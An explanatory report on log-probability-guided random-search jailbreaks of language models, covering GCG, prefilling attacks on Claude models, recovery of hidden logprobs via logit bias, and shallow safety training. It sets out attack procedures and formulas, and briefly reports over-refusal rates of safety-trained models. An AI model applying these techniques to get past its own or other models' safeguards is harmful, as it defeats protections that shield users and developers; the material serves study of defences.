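# Random-search jailbreaks guided by log-probabilities, and why they transfer poorly between model families

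## Refusals, token probabilities and jailbreak attacks

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model produce content its developer trained it to withhold. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classes it as a prompting attack meant to get round restrictions on a model's outputs, such as refusals of harmful requests. People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand, but since 2023 researchers have also built programs that find them by optimisation. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) describes one of the simplest. The program adds a string of tokens, called an adversarial suffix, to the end of a request. It then changes a few of the tokens at random and keeps the change if the model becomes more likely to open its answer with a word such as "Sure". The suffix is often meaningless to a reader, and one that works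 on one model may have no effect on another.

### Tokens, log-probabilities and the chat template

A language model works on numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first cuts text into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and replaces each with its index in a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, has about 32,000 entries. Developers build their own tokenizers, so two models can receive the same string as different sequences of tokens.

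The model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, given the tokens so far. The chat software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. With greedy decoding, it always picks the most probable token, while a higher "temperature" setting makes it pick less probable tokens more often.

A log-probability, or logprob, is the logarithm of one of these probabilities. Suppose a user asks for the name of a fruit, and the model gives "Apple" a probability of 0.60, "Banana" 0.25 and "Sure" 0.01, with the rest spread over other tokens. The natural logarithms are −0.51, −1.39 and −4.61. If a small change to the prompt raises the probability of "Sure" to 0.02, its logprob rises by 0.69 to −3.91. A rise from one in a million to two in a million produces the same gain. An attacker who sees logprobs can therefore measure progress long before the target token appears in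 the output. Logarithms also make longer phrases easy to handle, because a phrase's logprob is the sum of its tokens' logprobs, each computed given the tokens before it.

The software wraps the user's message in a chat template, a fixed layout of markers showing where the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's turn and the assistant's turn begin. The answer starts right after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and its first token often determines whether the model refuses or complies. The attacker's prompt template is separate, hand-written text placed around the request inside the user's turn.

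### How safety training teaches refusal

After pretraining, a model has learned to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and it will continue a harmful request about as readily as a harmless one. Developers change this in later stages of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which is marked as better.

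*Llama 2* (2023) describes both stages in unusual detail. Annotators wrote prompts meant to draw out unsafe answers, combining a topic (such as crime or bad medical advice) with a style of asking (such as role play, misspelling or a false premise). They then wrote a safe answer to each prompt, and Meta fine-tuned the model on the pairs. After a few thousand examples, Meta switched to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compared several of the model's answers and chose the safest. Meta trained a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then trained the chat model to give answers that the reward model scored highly. An early version of the chat model wrote a scam email when asked, but a version trained with RLHF declined and explained why.

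RLHF is laborious, and many open projects now use a simpler method. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) describes a way to train the chat model directly on the preferences, with a classification-style loss and no reinforcement learning. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, post-trained 150 small models with a current recipe of this kind, which includes safety examples in supervised fine-tuning and then applies direct preference optimisation.

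Refusal training works well on plain requests. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) gave eight open models 200 harmful English requests, and each model complied unsafely with between 0% and 13% of them. The training also makes models refuse some harmless requests. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, complied with none of the 200 harmful requests but refused 31.8% of benign prompts written to resemble harmful ones. The true rate of wrong refusals is probably lower, because human raters agreed with only 65% of the "benign" labels they checked.

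The protection is also weak. Apertus-v1.5-8B, a small open model in the same comparison, complied with 1.8% of harmful requests adapted to local languages and cultures. When Neuwinger and colleagues wrapped such requests in jailbreak text, it complied with 24.6%. Safety training had made the model likely to refuse certain inputs but had not removed its ability to comply.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) traces part of this brittleness to what the training rewards. A model that learns when to refuse is learning to classify requests, and the same request can be worded in many ways. OpenAI's o3 model answered a neutrally worded technical question about igniting fireworks, but refused when a slightly more suspicious wording asked for the same information. For GPT-5, OpenAI based the reward on the answer instead of the request. The new reward multiplies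 a helpfulness score by a safety score, both between 0 and 1, so a clearly unsafe answer earns nothing however helpful it is. A model trained this way can open in a friendly manner and still leave out the dangerous part, so a compliant first word is probably weaker evidence of a jailbreak than it was for models in 2023.

### The attacker's problem

Andriushchenko and colleagues state the task in one line. Let R be a harmful request, let LLM(P) be the model's answer to a prompt P, and let JUDGE be a rule, model or person that reads an answer together with R and returns YES or NO. The attacker must

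find a token sequence P such that JUDGE(LLM(P), R) = YES.

P need not resemble R, be readable, or be short. The judge compares the answer with the original request, so a prompt that gets the model to talk about something else does not count as a success. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests for which the judge returns YES, so any mistakes the judge makes affect the ASR.

Trying every P is infeasible, because a suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can take about 10^90 forms. The judge is little help in choosing among them, since it returns NO for nearly all of them and a NO doesn't show how to improve the suffix. Optimisation attacks therefore replace the judge, during the search, with a number that changes gradually, usually the probability of a compliant opening.

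### Three levels of access

Whether an attacker can compute such a number depends on what the model's owner reveals. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes black-box access, where the user sees only outputs, from white-box access, where the user has the weights, the internal activations and the gradients (derivatives that measure how a small change in the input would change the output). Everything in between is grey-box. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes log-probabilities as grey-box, along with some much more intrusive forms of access such as fine-tuning on custom data. For jailbreaks, the narrower division that Andriushchenko and colleagues applied to their targets is more useful.

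| Access | What the attacker can use | Attacks it permits | Examples from the 2024 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | Gradients, activations, the probability of any token | Gradient-guided suffix search, random search, and everything below | Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma |
| Log-probabilities through an API | Answers, plus logprobs for the likeliest tokens | Random search, and everything below except prefilling where the API does not offer it | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o |
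| Text only | Answers | Hand-written prompts, rewriting by a second language model, suffixes found on another model, prefilling where the API allows it | Claude 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet |

Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's answer for it. If an API allows this, the attacker can supply the compliant opening directly instead of searching for a suffix that produces it. Another attack uses a second model to reword the request after each refusal, and it requires access only to the target's answers. An open-weight model is exposed to all of these attacks, and its developer cannot later withdraw the access they rely on.

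### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the forerunner of the random-search attack. GCG needs the model's full weights, and it optimises a suffix placed after the user's request while leaving the request itself unchanged.

The attacker first fixes a target phrase, an affirmative opening that repeats the request, such as "Sure, here is how to bake bread" for a request about baking bread. The loss is the negative log-probability of that phrase given the whole prompt, so a lower loss means the phrase is more likely. Zou and colleagues chose a full phrase because a suffix can make a single word like "Sure" more probable without getting the harmful request answered, for example by telling the model to forget the question and tell a joke.

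Each step of the search then runs as follows:

1. For every position in the suffix, the gradient of the loss gives a rough estimate of how much each vocabulary token would help if it stood there. GCG keeps the 256 most promising tokens per position.
2. From this pool GCG draws 512 candidate suffixes at random, each differing from the current one by a single token.
3. It runs the model on all 512 to get their exact losses, and the candidate with the lowest loss becomes the new suffix.

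The gradient is used only to shortlist token swaps. It predicts their effects unreliably because it describes infinitesimal changes, and replacing one token with another is a discrete jump. The third step therefore checks each candidate exactly by running the model on it. This check takes most of the computation, since 500 iterations with 512 candidates each require 256,000 runs of the model for one suffix.

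Suffixes fitted to single requests succeeded on 99 of 100 requests with Vicuna-7B, an open chat model with little resistance, and on 56 of 100 with Llama-2-7B-Chat. Zou and colleagues also fitted one suffix to 25 requests together by summing the losses, and on Llama 2 this shared suffix worked for 84 of 100 requests not used in the optimisation. So the suffix exploited something more general about how the model refuses than the wording of particular requests. Some GCG suffixes also worked on commercial models whose weights were not public, though their success varied widely.

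### Adaptive and transfer attacks

An adaptive attack is one designed for the particular model or defence under test. The idea comes from research on image classifiers and similar systems, where new defences repeatedly withstood standard attacks but failed against tailored ones. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences, although most of the defences' creators had already tried to test them adaptively. No single strategy was enough for all thirteen, and they concluded that such attacks cannot be fully automated. Andriushchenko and colleagues applied the principle to language models in a limited form, adapting the attack to each model but not to each request.

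In a transfer attack, the attacker optimises a prompt on a source model and then tries it on a different target model. NIST distinguishes transferability, where a prompt works across many models, from universality, where it works across many requests. A prompt can easily be universal without being transferable.

When the target model returns only text, the obvious option is to transfer an attack from another model. This is a weak test of robustness. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) point out in *JailbreakBench* that attacks transferred from an undefended model give only a lower bound on how often a determined attacker would succeed against a defended one. Fitting a prompt closely to one model may also hurt transfer by exploiting quirks that no other model shares. Those quirks need not come from the developer's choices. Chang and colleagues found that even with the same training data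 and safety training, models pretrained with different random seeds were vulnerable to noticeably different jailbreaks.

### The request sets

AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues released with GCG, contains 500 harmful instructions and 500 harmful strings for a model to reproduce exactly. Andriushchenko and colleagues used 50 of its requests, which an earlier team had selected to be distinct from one another. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) has 510 behaviours, 400 text and 110 involving an image. JailbreakBench pairs 100 harmful behaviours in ten categories with 100 benign ones on the same topics, so that evaluators don't mistake a model that refuses everything for a safe one. Because 18% of JailbreakBench's harmful behaviours come from AdvBench and 27% from HarmBench and a related competition, agreement between these benchmarks is weaker confirmation than it looks. *MLCommons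 Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) concentrates on the testing procedure, since how evaluators run and grade a test can shift the result as much as the attack does.

### The parts of the random-search attack

Andriushchenko and colleagues kept GCG's suffix and its goal of an affirmative opening, but dropped the gradients. Their attack starts with a hand-written template and an initial suffix. It then makes random changes to the suffix and keeps those that raise the logprob of a single target token, usually "Sure", at the first position of the answer. On some models, the starting prompt accounts for most of the attack's success.

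## The log-probability signal and how model providers expose it

The score that guides the random search is simple to write down. Let P(s) be the full prompt with suffix s in place, and let t be the target token. The attack that Andriushchenko and colleagues built looks for the s that maximises

log p(t | P(s)),

where p is the probability the model gives to t as the first token of its answer. GCG instead minimises a loss over a whole target sentence of n tokens, y₁ to yₙ:

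−[log p(y₁ | P(s)) + log p(y₂ | P(s), y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | P(s), y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)].

If t and y₁ are both "Sure", the first-token score is the first term inside the brackets. The random search does not use the rest of the sentence.

### One token or a whole sentence

Part of the reason is the number of queries required. Someone who holds the weights can compute all n terms in a single run of the model, but an API may require separate queries for each token. *PAL* (Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's API with a whole-sentence target. Its targets averaged about 18 tokens and each token could take two queries, so fully scoring 32 candidates could take about 1,150 queries. At that rate, 25,000 queries would allow only 21 steps of 32 candidates each. Scoring only the first token takes one query per candidate, provided the API reports the target token, so the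 same number of queries would cover 25,000 candidates.

The whole-sentence loss can also rank candidates badly. Suppose the request is for the name of a fruit and the target is "Sure, here is a fruit". With suffix A, the model starts with "Sure" with probability 0.10, and then completes the sentence with probability 0.86. With suffix B, those probabilities are 0.60 and 0.08. The logprob of the whole sentence is −2.45 for A and −3.04 for B, so A has the lower loss. Under greedy decoding, however, the model starts with "Sure" when given B, but not when given A if any other token has a probability above 0.10. Sitawarin and colleagues argued that the later tokens don't matter if the first one never appears, because their probabilities are all conditional on it. Their attack therefore stops scoring a candidate as soon as the model's output departs from the target.

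A suffix can make the model say "Sure" without answering the request, which is why Zou and colleagues targeted a full phrase instead of the first token. Andriushchenko and colleagues handled this with the prompt template, which already asks for the full opening sentence and for an answer that stays on the topic, so the search only has to make the first word likely. They also tried "exactly" and "certainly" as targets and saw no improvement. The best target token depends on the hand-written template. For R2D2, a model that its developers had trained to withstand GCG, they used a different template and switched the target to "Step" to match it.

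The logprob of one token is not enough when the attacker wants an exact string rather than any compliant answer. In *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) used the summed logprob of the entire string to try to make GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct reproduce 574 harmful strings exactly. They succeeded on 86% of the strings, for at most 20 cents each. The rate was 97.9% for strings no longer than the 20-token prompt and fell steeply for longer ones. In the same study, AutoDAN, which is designed to get past refusals, reproduced only one of the 574 strings on Vicuna-7B. Jailbreaking is easier because many different answers count as success.

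### Shallow safety training

A one-token target would be a poor choice if models could easily return to refusing after a compliant opening. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that many can't. They call safety training shallow when it changes a model's output probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of the answer. Let x be a harmful request and h a harmful answer whose first token is h₁. The probability of the whole answer is

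p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(rest of h | x, h₁).

Training can make this product tiny by shrinking only the first factor. The second factor may stay close to 1, in which case anything that makes the model produce h₁ will very likely make it produce the rest.

Refusals tend to start the same way. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Qi and colleagues also tested base models, which had no safety training, by starting their answers with refusal words. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions when it answered freely, but only 2.1% when its answer had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". For the Gemma base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A base model has learned from ordinary text that people who begin by declining usually go on to decline, so a developer can get most of the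 visible safety by training only the opening words.

To see whether developers' training had in fact taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared chat models with their base models at each position of a harmful answer. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they separate:

D = Σᵥ p_chat(v) log [p_chat(v) / p_base(v)],

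with the sum running over every token v in the vocabulary. For both Llama and Gemma, D was much larger at the first few tokens than later on. This fits the claim but doesn't isolate safety, since chat training also changes tone and layout, and those changes may show most at the start of an answer too.

The proposed cause is the training data. People who write example answers don't write half a harmful answer and then a refusal, so the supervised fine-tuning data contains no such cases. In RLHF, the reward model scores answers that the chat model produced. Once the chat model nearly always opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets hardly any feedback on what to do after one.

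Prefilling tests the claim more directly, because it forces the opening and leaves the continuation to the model. Qi and colleagues fed Llama-2-7B-Chat the first tokens of harmful answers. With five tokens, 42.1% of its continuations were harmful, compared with almost none without a prefill. The rate rose to 51.5% with ten tokens, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40. Most of the increase came from the first five tokens, as the theory predicts. But more than 40% of the attempts failed even after 40 tokens of harmful text, so the training affected more than the opening to some extent.

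Two further experiments changed the model's training. In the first, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 safety examples. Half were ordinary refusals, and half were harmful answers that switched to a refusal after 1 to 100 tokens. They mixed in harmless instructions to preserve the model's usefulness.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
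| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG suffix, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG suffix, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The retrained model's win rate on a general helpfulness test fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. Prefilling nearly stopped working, but GCG still succeeded on almost a fifth of the requests. GCG could adapt because it optimised new suffixes against the retrained model, while the prefill was fixed. Some of those suffixes probably also affect more than the opening words of the answer, since they remain in the prompt while the model writes all of it.

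The second experiment tested fine-tuning attacks, which retrain a chat model on harmful examples. Six training steps on 100 such examples raised the harmful-answer rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the model's probabilities changed most at the first tokens. Qi and colleagues then repeated the attack with a training objective that strongly discouraged changes to the first five tokens and only weakly discouraged changes to later ones. The rate ended at 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning, which is hard to explain unless safety training mainly affects the first few tokens.

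Later work suggests that shallowness comes from developers' training methods and can be reduced. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard direct preference optimisation with a version that presents the training examples in stages. Across three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total. The gain persisted well into the answer, with average suppression between positions 20 and 100 reaching 9.0, compared with 3.3 for the standard version. The models trained in stages also resisted prefilling better.

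*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) looks at a model's internal activations instead of its outputs. It inserts the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and reads the activations there. Those activations separated harmful from harmless answers more clearly as the answer grew longer. Activations at the last token of the answer itself gave a much weaker signal. Even while a model continues a harmful answer, its activations may therefore clearly indicate that the answer is harmful.

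### Prefilling on Claude models

Anthropic's API gave Andriushchenko and colleagues no logprobs but did allow prefilling, and they used the target sentence itself as the prefill. Combined with their template, this succeeded on 100% of the 50 AdvBench requests for every Claude model they tested, according to their GPT-4 judge. Each try is one sampled answer, and when ten tries are allowed, a request counts as a success if at least one try succeeds.

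| Model | Template only, 1 try | Prefill only, 1 try | Both, 1 try | Both, 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 70% | 72% | 82% | 100% |
| Claude 2.0 | 92% | 30% | 92% | 100% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | 16% | 14% | 64% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 64% | 96% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2% | 34% | 98% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 64% | 76% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% | 36% | 100% | 100% |

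The results on the three Claude 3 models are the best evidence for the shallow-training account. The template alone almost never worked on them, but adding a prefilled, compliant first sentence raised the success rate to between 76% and 98% in a single try. On Claude 2.0, the prefill added nothing to a template that already worked. The prefill alone was also much weaker than the combination on most models, so the opening words were rarely the whole explanation. The experiment also doesn't show that one token would have been enough, because the prefill was a full sentence that restated the request.

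The attack on Claude 2.1 reached a 100% success rate only after 100 tries, and some of the apparent successes were empty. In the examples that Andriushchenko and colleagues give, the model repeated the requested opening and a list of numbered steps but put no content in them. GPT-4 still gave these answers the top score of 10, and a simple rule-based judge accepted them too. Such errors matter more when there are many tries. If a judge wrongly accepted 1% of empty answers, and its errors were independent, it would accept at least one of 100 empty answers for 63% of requests. The 100% for Claude 2.1 is therefore an upper limit, and the 14% from a single try better reflects how the model usually responded.

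The judges' results also differed on models for which the researchers reported no special problem. With the prefill alone and ten tries, the success rate on Claude 3 Haiku was 98% according to GPT-4 and 32% according to the rule-based judge. When the researchers also used the template, the rates were much closer, at 100% and 90%.

### When "Sure" is followed by a refusal

In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) ran the random-search attack on ten open models, using 300 HarmBench requests and giving every model Llama 2's safety system prompt. The attack succeeded on 82% to 98% of requests for nine of the models, but on 46% for Gemma-7B. The search raised the target token's probability fairly quickly on Gemma-7B, but the model often produced that token and then immediately refused.

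Boreiko and colleagues saw these late refusals only when they used the safety system prompt. Andriushchenko and colleagues had attacked Gemma-7B without a system prompt, and random search alone succeeded on 84% of their requests. The two studies used different requests and judges, so the system prompt may not explain the whole gap. Still, the same model can refuse at the first token in one setting and at a later token in another, and the first-token score detects only refusals at the first token.

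Andriushchenko and colleagues found another failure when they varied the suffix length on Gemma-7B. Very long suffixes, such as those of 60 tokens, often led the model to output "Sure" and then answer an unrelated request. The 60-token run had the lowest success rate of all the lengths tested, but not the lowest average logprob for "Sure". A search guided by this logprob can therefore improve its score while the attack gets worse, and detecting this requires judging the full answer.

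### The top-20 limit and logit bias

An API usually returns logprobs for only the few most likely tokens, and if the target token is not among them, the search has no score to improve. OpenAI's chat API returned the top five when Sitawarin and colleagues tested it, and in normal use "Sure" was often missing. Andriushchenko and colleagues, who got the top 20, found the limit fairly harmless because a suitable prompt could usually get "Sure" onto the list before the search began.

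Sitawarin and colleagues recovered missing values with a setting called logit bias. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before the software converts all the scores into probabilities. Logit bias lets a customer add a constant to chosen tokens' logits, for example to ban a word. The attacker sends the same prompt twice, the second time with a bias b on the target token that is large enough to bring it onto the list. Let p₁ and p₁′ be the probabilities of the originally likeliest token in the first and second query, and let pₜ and pₜ′ be those of the target token. Only pₜ is hidden. The bias changes the gap between the two tokens' logprobs by exactly b, so

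log pₜ = log pₜ′ − log p₁′ + log p₁ − b.

In the earlier fruit example, "Apple" has a probability of 0.60 and "Sure" has a hidden probability of 0.01. A bias of 5 multiplies the weight of "Sure" by about 148. After the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, the second query returns about 0.600 for "Sure" and 0.243 for "Apple". The formula gives −0.511 + 1.417 − 0.511 − 5 = −4.605, which is the logarithm of 0.01.

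OpenAI removed these routes one at a time. Hayase and colleagues report that around September 2023 it stopped returning logprobs for text in the prompt, which had been an efficient way to score a whole target sentence. In March 2024 it changed the API so that logit bias no longer affected the reported logprobs. The second query then returned the same values as the first, so the formula no longer worked.

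Andriushchenko and colleagues concluded that the March 2024 change had made the earlier query-based attacks ineffective, but Hayase and colleagues say that a slower method still worked in May 2024. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) describes this method. Log-probabilities can still be recovered because the bias affects which token the model picks, even if it doesn't affect the reported numbers. With greedy decoding, the attacker can use binary search to find the smallest bias β that makes the model pick the target token. At that point the target token's score equals the top token's, so log pₜ = log p₁ − β. Finding β to within 0.01 in a range from 0 to 100 takes 14 queries, compared with one to read the value from a list. An 18-token sentence therefore takes about 250 queries per candidate.

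Logprobs could expose a company's secret system prompt, which gives providers a reason to restrict them apart from jailbreaks. Nazir and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct hidden prompts from the logprobs of the answers. It exactly recovered 51% of a held-out set of prompts to Llama 2 Chat, compared with 23% for the best earlier method.

### Noisy values from GPT-4 Turbo

Andriushchenko and colleagues sent GPT-4 Turbo the same query 1,000 times. They set the temperature to zero and fixed the seed, a number meant to make the sampling repeatable, but the logprobs for the first token still varied between queries.

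Noise in the log-probabilities matters because the search decides whether to keep a change by comparing two of them. If a random fluctuation raises the score of a useless change, the search keeps it. That inflated score then becomes the one to beat, so the search may reject real improvements that fall short of it. Averaging repeated queries reduces the noise slowly, since halving the random error takes four times as many queries. Even with this noise, the search succeeded on 96% of requests to GPT-4 Turbo when combined with the template and self-transfer.

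### What providers offered in late 2026

OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for its chat API, still describes options for returning up to 20 logprobs per position and for setting logit bias. It marks the seed setting as deprecated and does not guarantee repeatable results. It lists GPT-6 models but notes that support for options varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer.

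The restriction on those models appears to be broad. A customer in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* posted an error message stating that reasoning models do not support logprobs. Another, in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, wrote that this had been true since o1-preview, the reasoning model OpenAI released in 2024. Logprobs can be available when a model doesn't reason. A customer in *GPT-5.1/5.2* obtained them from both models by setting the reasoning effort to "none", and one in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* confirmed that a request for the top 20 worked on GPT-4.1 nano, which is not a reasoning model. These customer reports concern older models and don't settle what the GPT-6 models return.

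OpenAI scheduled shutdowns in September and October 2026 for the three checkpoints that Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked, so those experiments probably can no longer be repeated exactly.

Anthropic's models offered neither logprobs nor logit bias in early 2024, and the company's 2026 release notes give no sign that this has changed. An older Anthropic guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommended prefilling to skip preambles and to get answers in a fixed format such as JSON, but the Claude 4.6 models reject it. According to the error message, which a developer posted in *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable* in June 2026, the conversation must end with a user's message.

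Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that code written for Claude Haiku 4.5 can break on its October successor, Haiku 5.5, because prefills, temperature and related sampling settings can return an error there. This implies that Haiku 4.5 accepted them all. One attack in Qi and colleagues' tests relied on varying the sampling settings. Claude Sonnet 4.5, another model from before the change, was due for retirement on November 30, 2026. Prefilling therefore works on at most a few older Claude models.

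There is little public evidence about Google. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Jiri_Podivin asked about an error and was told that Gemini did not yet support logprobs through its OpenAI-compatible interface. The reply did not cover Google's own interface for Gemini, and nobody in the thread mentioned prefilling.

Without logprobs, an attacker can't run the usual random search directly on a model. Estimating the probabilities by repeated sampling works poorly when they are low. If "Sure" has a probability of 1%, it appears about once in 100 answers, and an attacker could barely measure an improvement to 2%. At one in a million, the attacker would have to pay for about a million answers to see it once, and most searches on well-protected models start with "Sure" very unlikely. Where logit bias still works, the attacker can use the halving method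 instead. Otherwise, only text-only attacks remain, such as transferring a suffix from another model.

Removing prefilling blocks a more direct attack, but it doesn't make the safety training any deeper. A model that would continue a harmful answer after a forced opening would also continue it if some other input led the model to produce that opening. None of these policies affects open-weight models.

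The restrictions also hurt people with no interest in jailbreaks. The customers in the OpenAI threads mostly wanted logprobs to measure how confident a model was in a classification. Outside safety testers can no longer run this attack on the deployed model and must use weaker ones. A low success rate may then be due as much to the missing logprobs as to the strength of the model's safety training.

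## The random search over the suffix

The search needs a way to change the suffix and the target token's logprob after each change. Andriushchenko and colleagues run it as follows:

1. Add an initial suffix of fixed length to the prompt and record the logprob of the target token.
2. Pick a random position in the suffix and replace a few adjacent tokens there with random ones.
3. Query the model with the changed suffix.
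4. If the logprob has risen, keep the change. Otherwise, go back to the previous suffix.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack succeeds or the iterations run out.

A rising logprob doesn't guarantee a harmful answer, so the attack also uses GPT-4 as a judge to decide when to stop early, according to *Claudini* (2026), a comparison of suffix-optimisation methods. If the iterations run out first, the attacker can restart the search, since different random changes may work better.

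Restarts help because the search keeps only improvements, so it can get stuck at a local optimum. This is a suffix that no single permitted change improves, even though a very different suffix would score far higher. If each run had an independent 20% chance of success, at least one of ten runs would succeed 89% of the time. Real runs aren't fully independent, since some requests are hard from every starting point.

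GCG is also greedy, and Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breadth Beats Depth* that a single deep search can miss promising regions. Their method runs several short searches and continues only the promising ones. It raised the success rates of several GCG variants and took less time. They did not test random search, but it is likely to have the same problem because it keeps only improvements.

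### A toy example

Suppose a user asks for the name of a fruit, and the attacker wants the answer to start with "Banana". The suffix consists of four words drawn from a vocabulary of five: moon, river, seven, soft and yellow. Each proposal replaces two adjacent words. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Proposal | Suffix | Probability of "Banana" | Logprob | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
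| Start | moon moon moon moon | 0.05 | −3.00 | – |
| 1 | moon river seven moon | 0.04 | −3.22 | Rejected |
| 2 | yellow river moon moon | 0.12 | −2.12 | Kept |
| 3 | yellow river soft seven | 0.10 | −2.30 | Rejected |
| 4 | yellow soft moon moon | 0.30 | −1.20 | Kept |
| 5 | yellow soft seven river | 0.45 | −0.80 | Kept |

Proposal 3 scores higher than the starting suffix, but the search rejects it because it scores lower than proposal 2. After proposal 4, the model still answers "Apple", which has a probability of 0.40. Proposal 5 lowers the probability of "Apple" to 0.25, so with greedy decoding the model answers "Banana" and the search stops.

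The last step also shows why changing several tokens at once can help. Suppose changing only the third word to "seven" would have lowered the probability of "Banana" to 0.28, and changing only the fourth to "river" would have lowered it to 0.27. A search that changed one word at a time would have rejected both changes and never found the combination.

In the toy case, one proposal can reach 64 of the 624 other suffixes, so the search could soon try them all. A real suffix of 25 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 800,000 neighbours that differ by one token, and 10,000 proposals cover at most 1.25% of them. The search can therefore work only if helpful changes are fairly common or the starting prompt is already close to success.

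### Origins in control theory and image attacks

Random search predates language models by decades. Rastrigin (1960), in *Extremum control by means of random scan*, proposed a random method for finding the best settings of a system with many adjustable parameters and described a device that carried it out. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, credit the general technique to a 1963 work by Rastrigin. In that version, the search takes steps of fixed length in random directions and keeps each step that improves the result.

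Square Attack applied random search to image classifiers, and three of its four authors later wrote the language-model attack. The attacker sees only the classifier's scores and tries to make it mislabel a picture by slightly changing the pixels. At each step, the attack changes the colours in a randomly placed square and keeps the change if the correct label's score falls relative to the highest score among the other labels. It stops once the classifier mislabels the picture.

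The squares start large and shrink. In a run of 10,000 iterations, the attack halves the share of pixels it changes eight times, first at iterations 10, 50, 200 and 1,000. Large changes make fast progress at first, while small ones are better for refining a nearly finished attack. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the attack needed between 1.8 and 3 times fewer queries than the best earlier method of its kind. It sometimes also beat attacks that used gradients. Defences that make a model's gradients uninformative without making the model more robust don't hinder this search, because it doesn't use gradients.

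The language-model attack kept Square Attack's local changes, acceptance rule and early stopping, but lost its mathematical guarantee. The Square Attack paper proves that, for a smooth function of continuous variables, a version of random search with suitably small steps approaches a point where the gradient is zero. Tokens are discrete, so the steps can't be made arbitrarily small. Replacing a single token can change the model's output a great deal, and no theorem guarantees that the search will converge to a useful suffix.

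### Published settings and running time

Andriushchenko and colleagues used 25-token suffixes, with up to 10,000 iterations per run and up to 10 restarts. One request could therefore take up to 100,000 queries, compared with 256,000 forward passes for a standard GCG attack.

On Llama-3-8B, 4,000 iterations took 20.9 minutes on one A100, a data-centre GPU, or about 0.3 seconds per iteration. At that speed, a full run of 10,000 iterations would take 52 minutes, and ten full runs almost nine hours, but most attacks ended far sooner. When the search started from a suffix that had already worked on an easier request (self-transfer), most requests took fewer than 200 iterations, or about a minute.

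Each query takes longer in random search than in GCG. Sitawarin and colleagues report two to four hours per request on an A100 for their gradient-based attacks, which ran 500 steps of 512 candidates. That is roughly 0.03 to 0.06 seconds per candidate. The comparison is rough because the models and prompts differ, but part of the difference comes from how the two searches work. GCG's 512 candidates are all changes to the same suffix, so the GPU can process many of them together. Random search must accept or reject each change before it can propose the next one.

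### Suffix length

On Gemma-7B, suffixes well beyond 25 tokens did worse, even though a longer suffix allows more possible solutions.

Longer suffixes are harder to optimise. If each proposal changes one token, 10,000 proposals give each position about 400 tries in a 25-token suffix but only about 167 in a 60-token one. Changing one token in 60 probably also affects the output less on average, which makes improvements harder to find.

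The other reason is that the model's answers drift off topic, as they did in the 60-token runs. A long string of random tokens gives the model more text to interpret, and some of it may look like a separate task.

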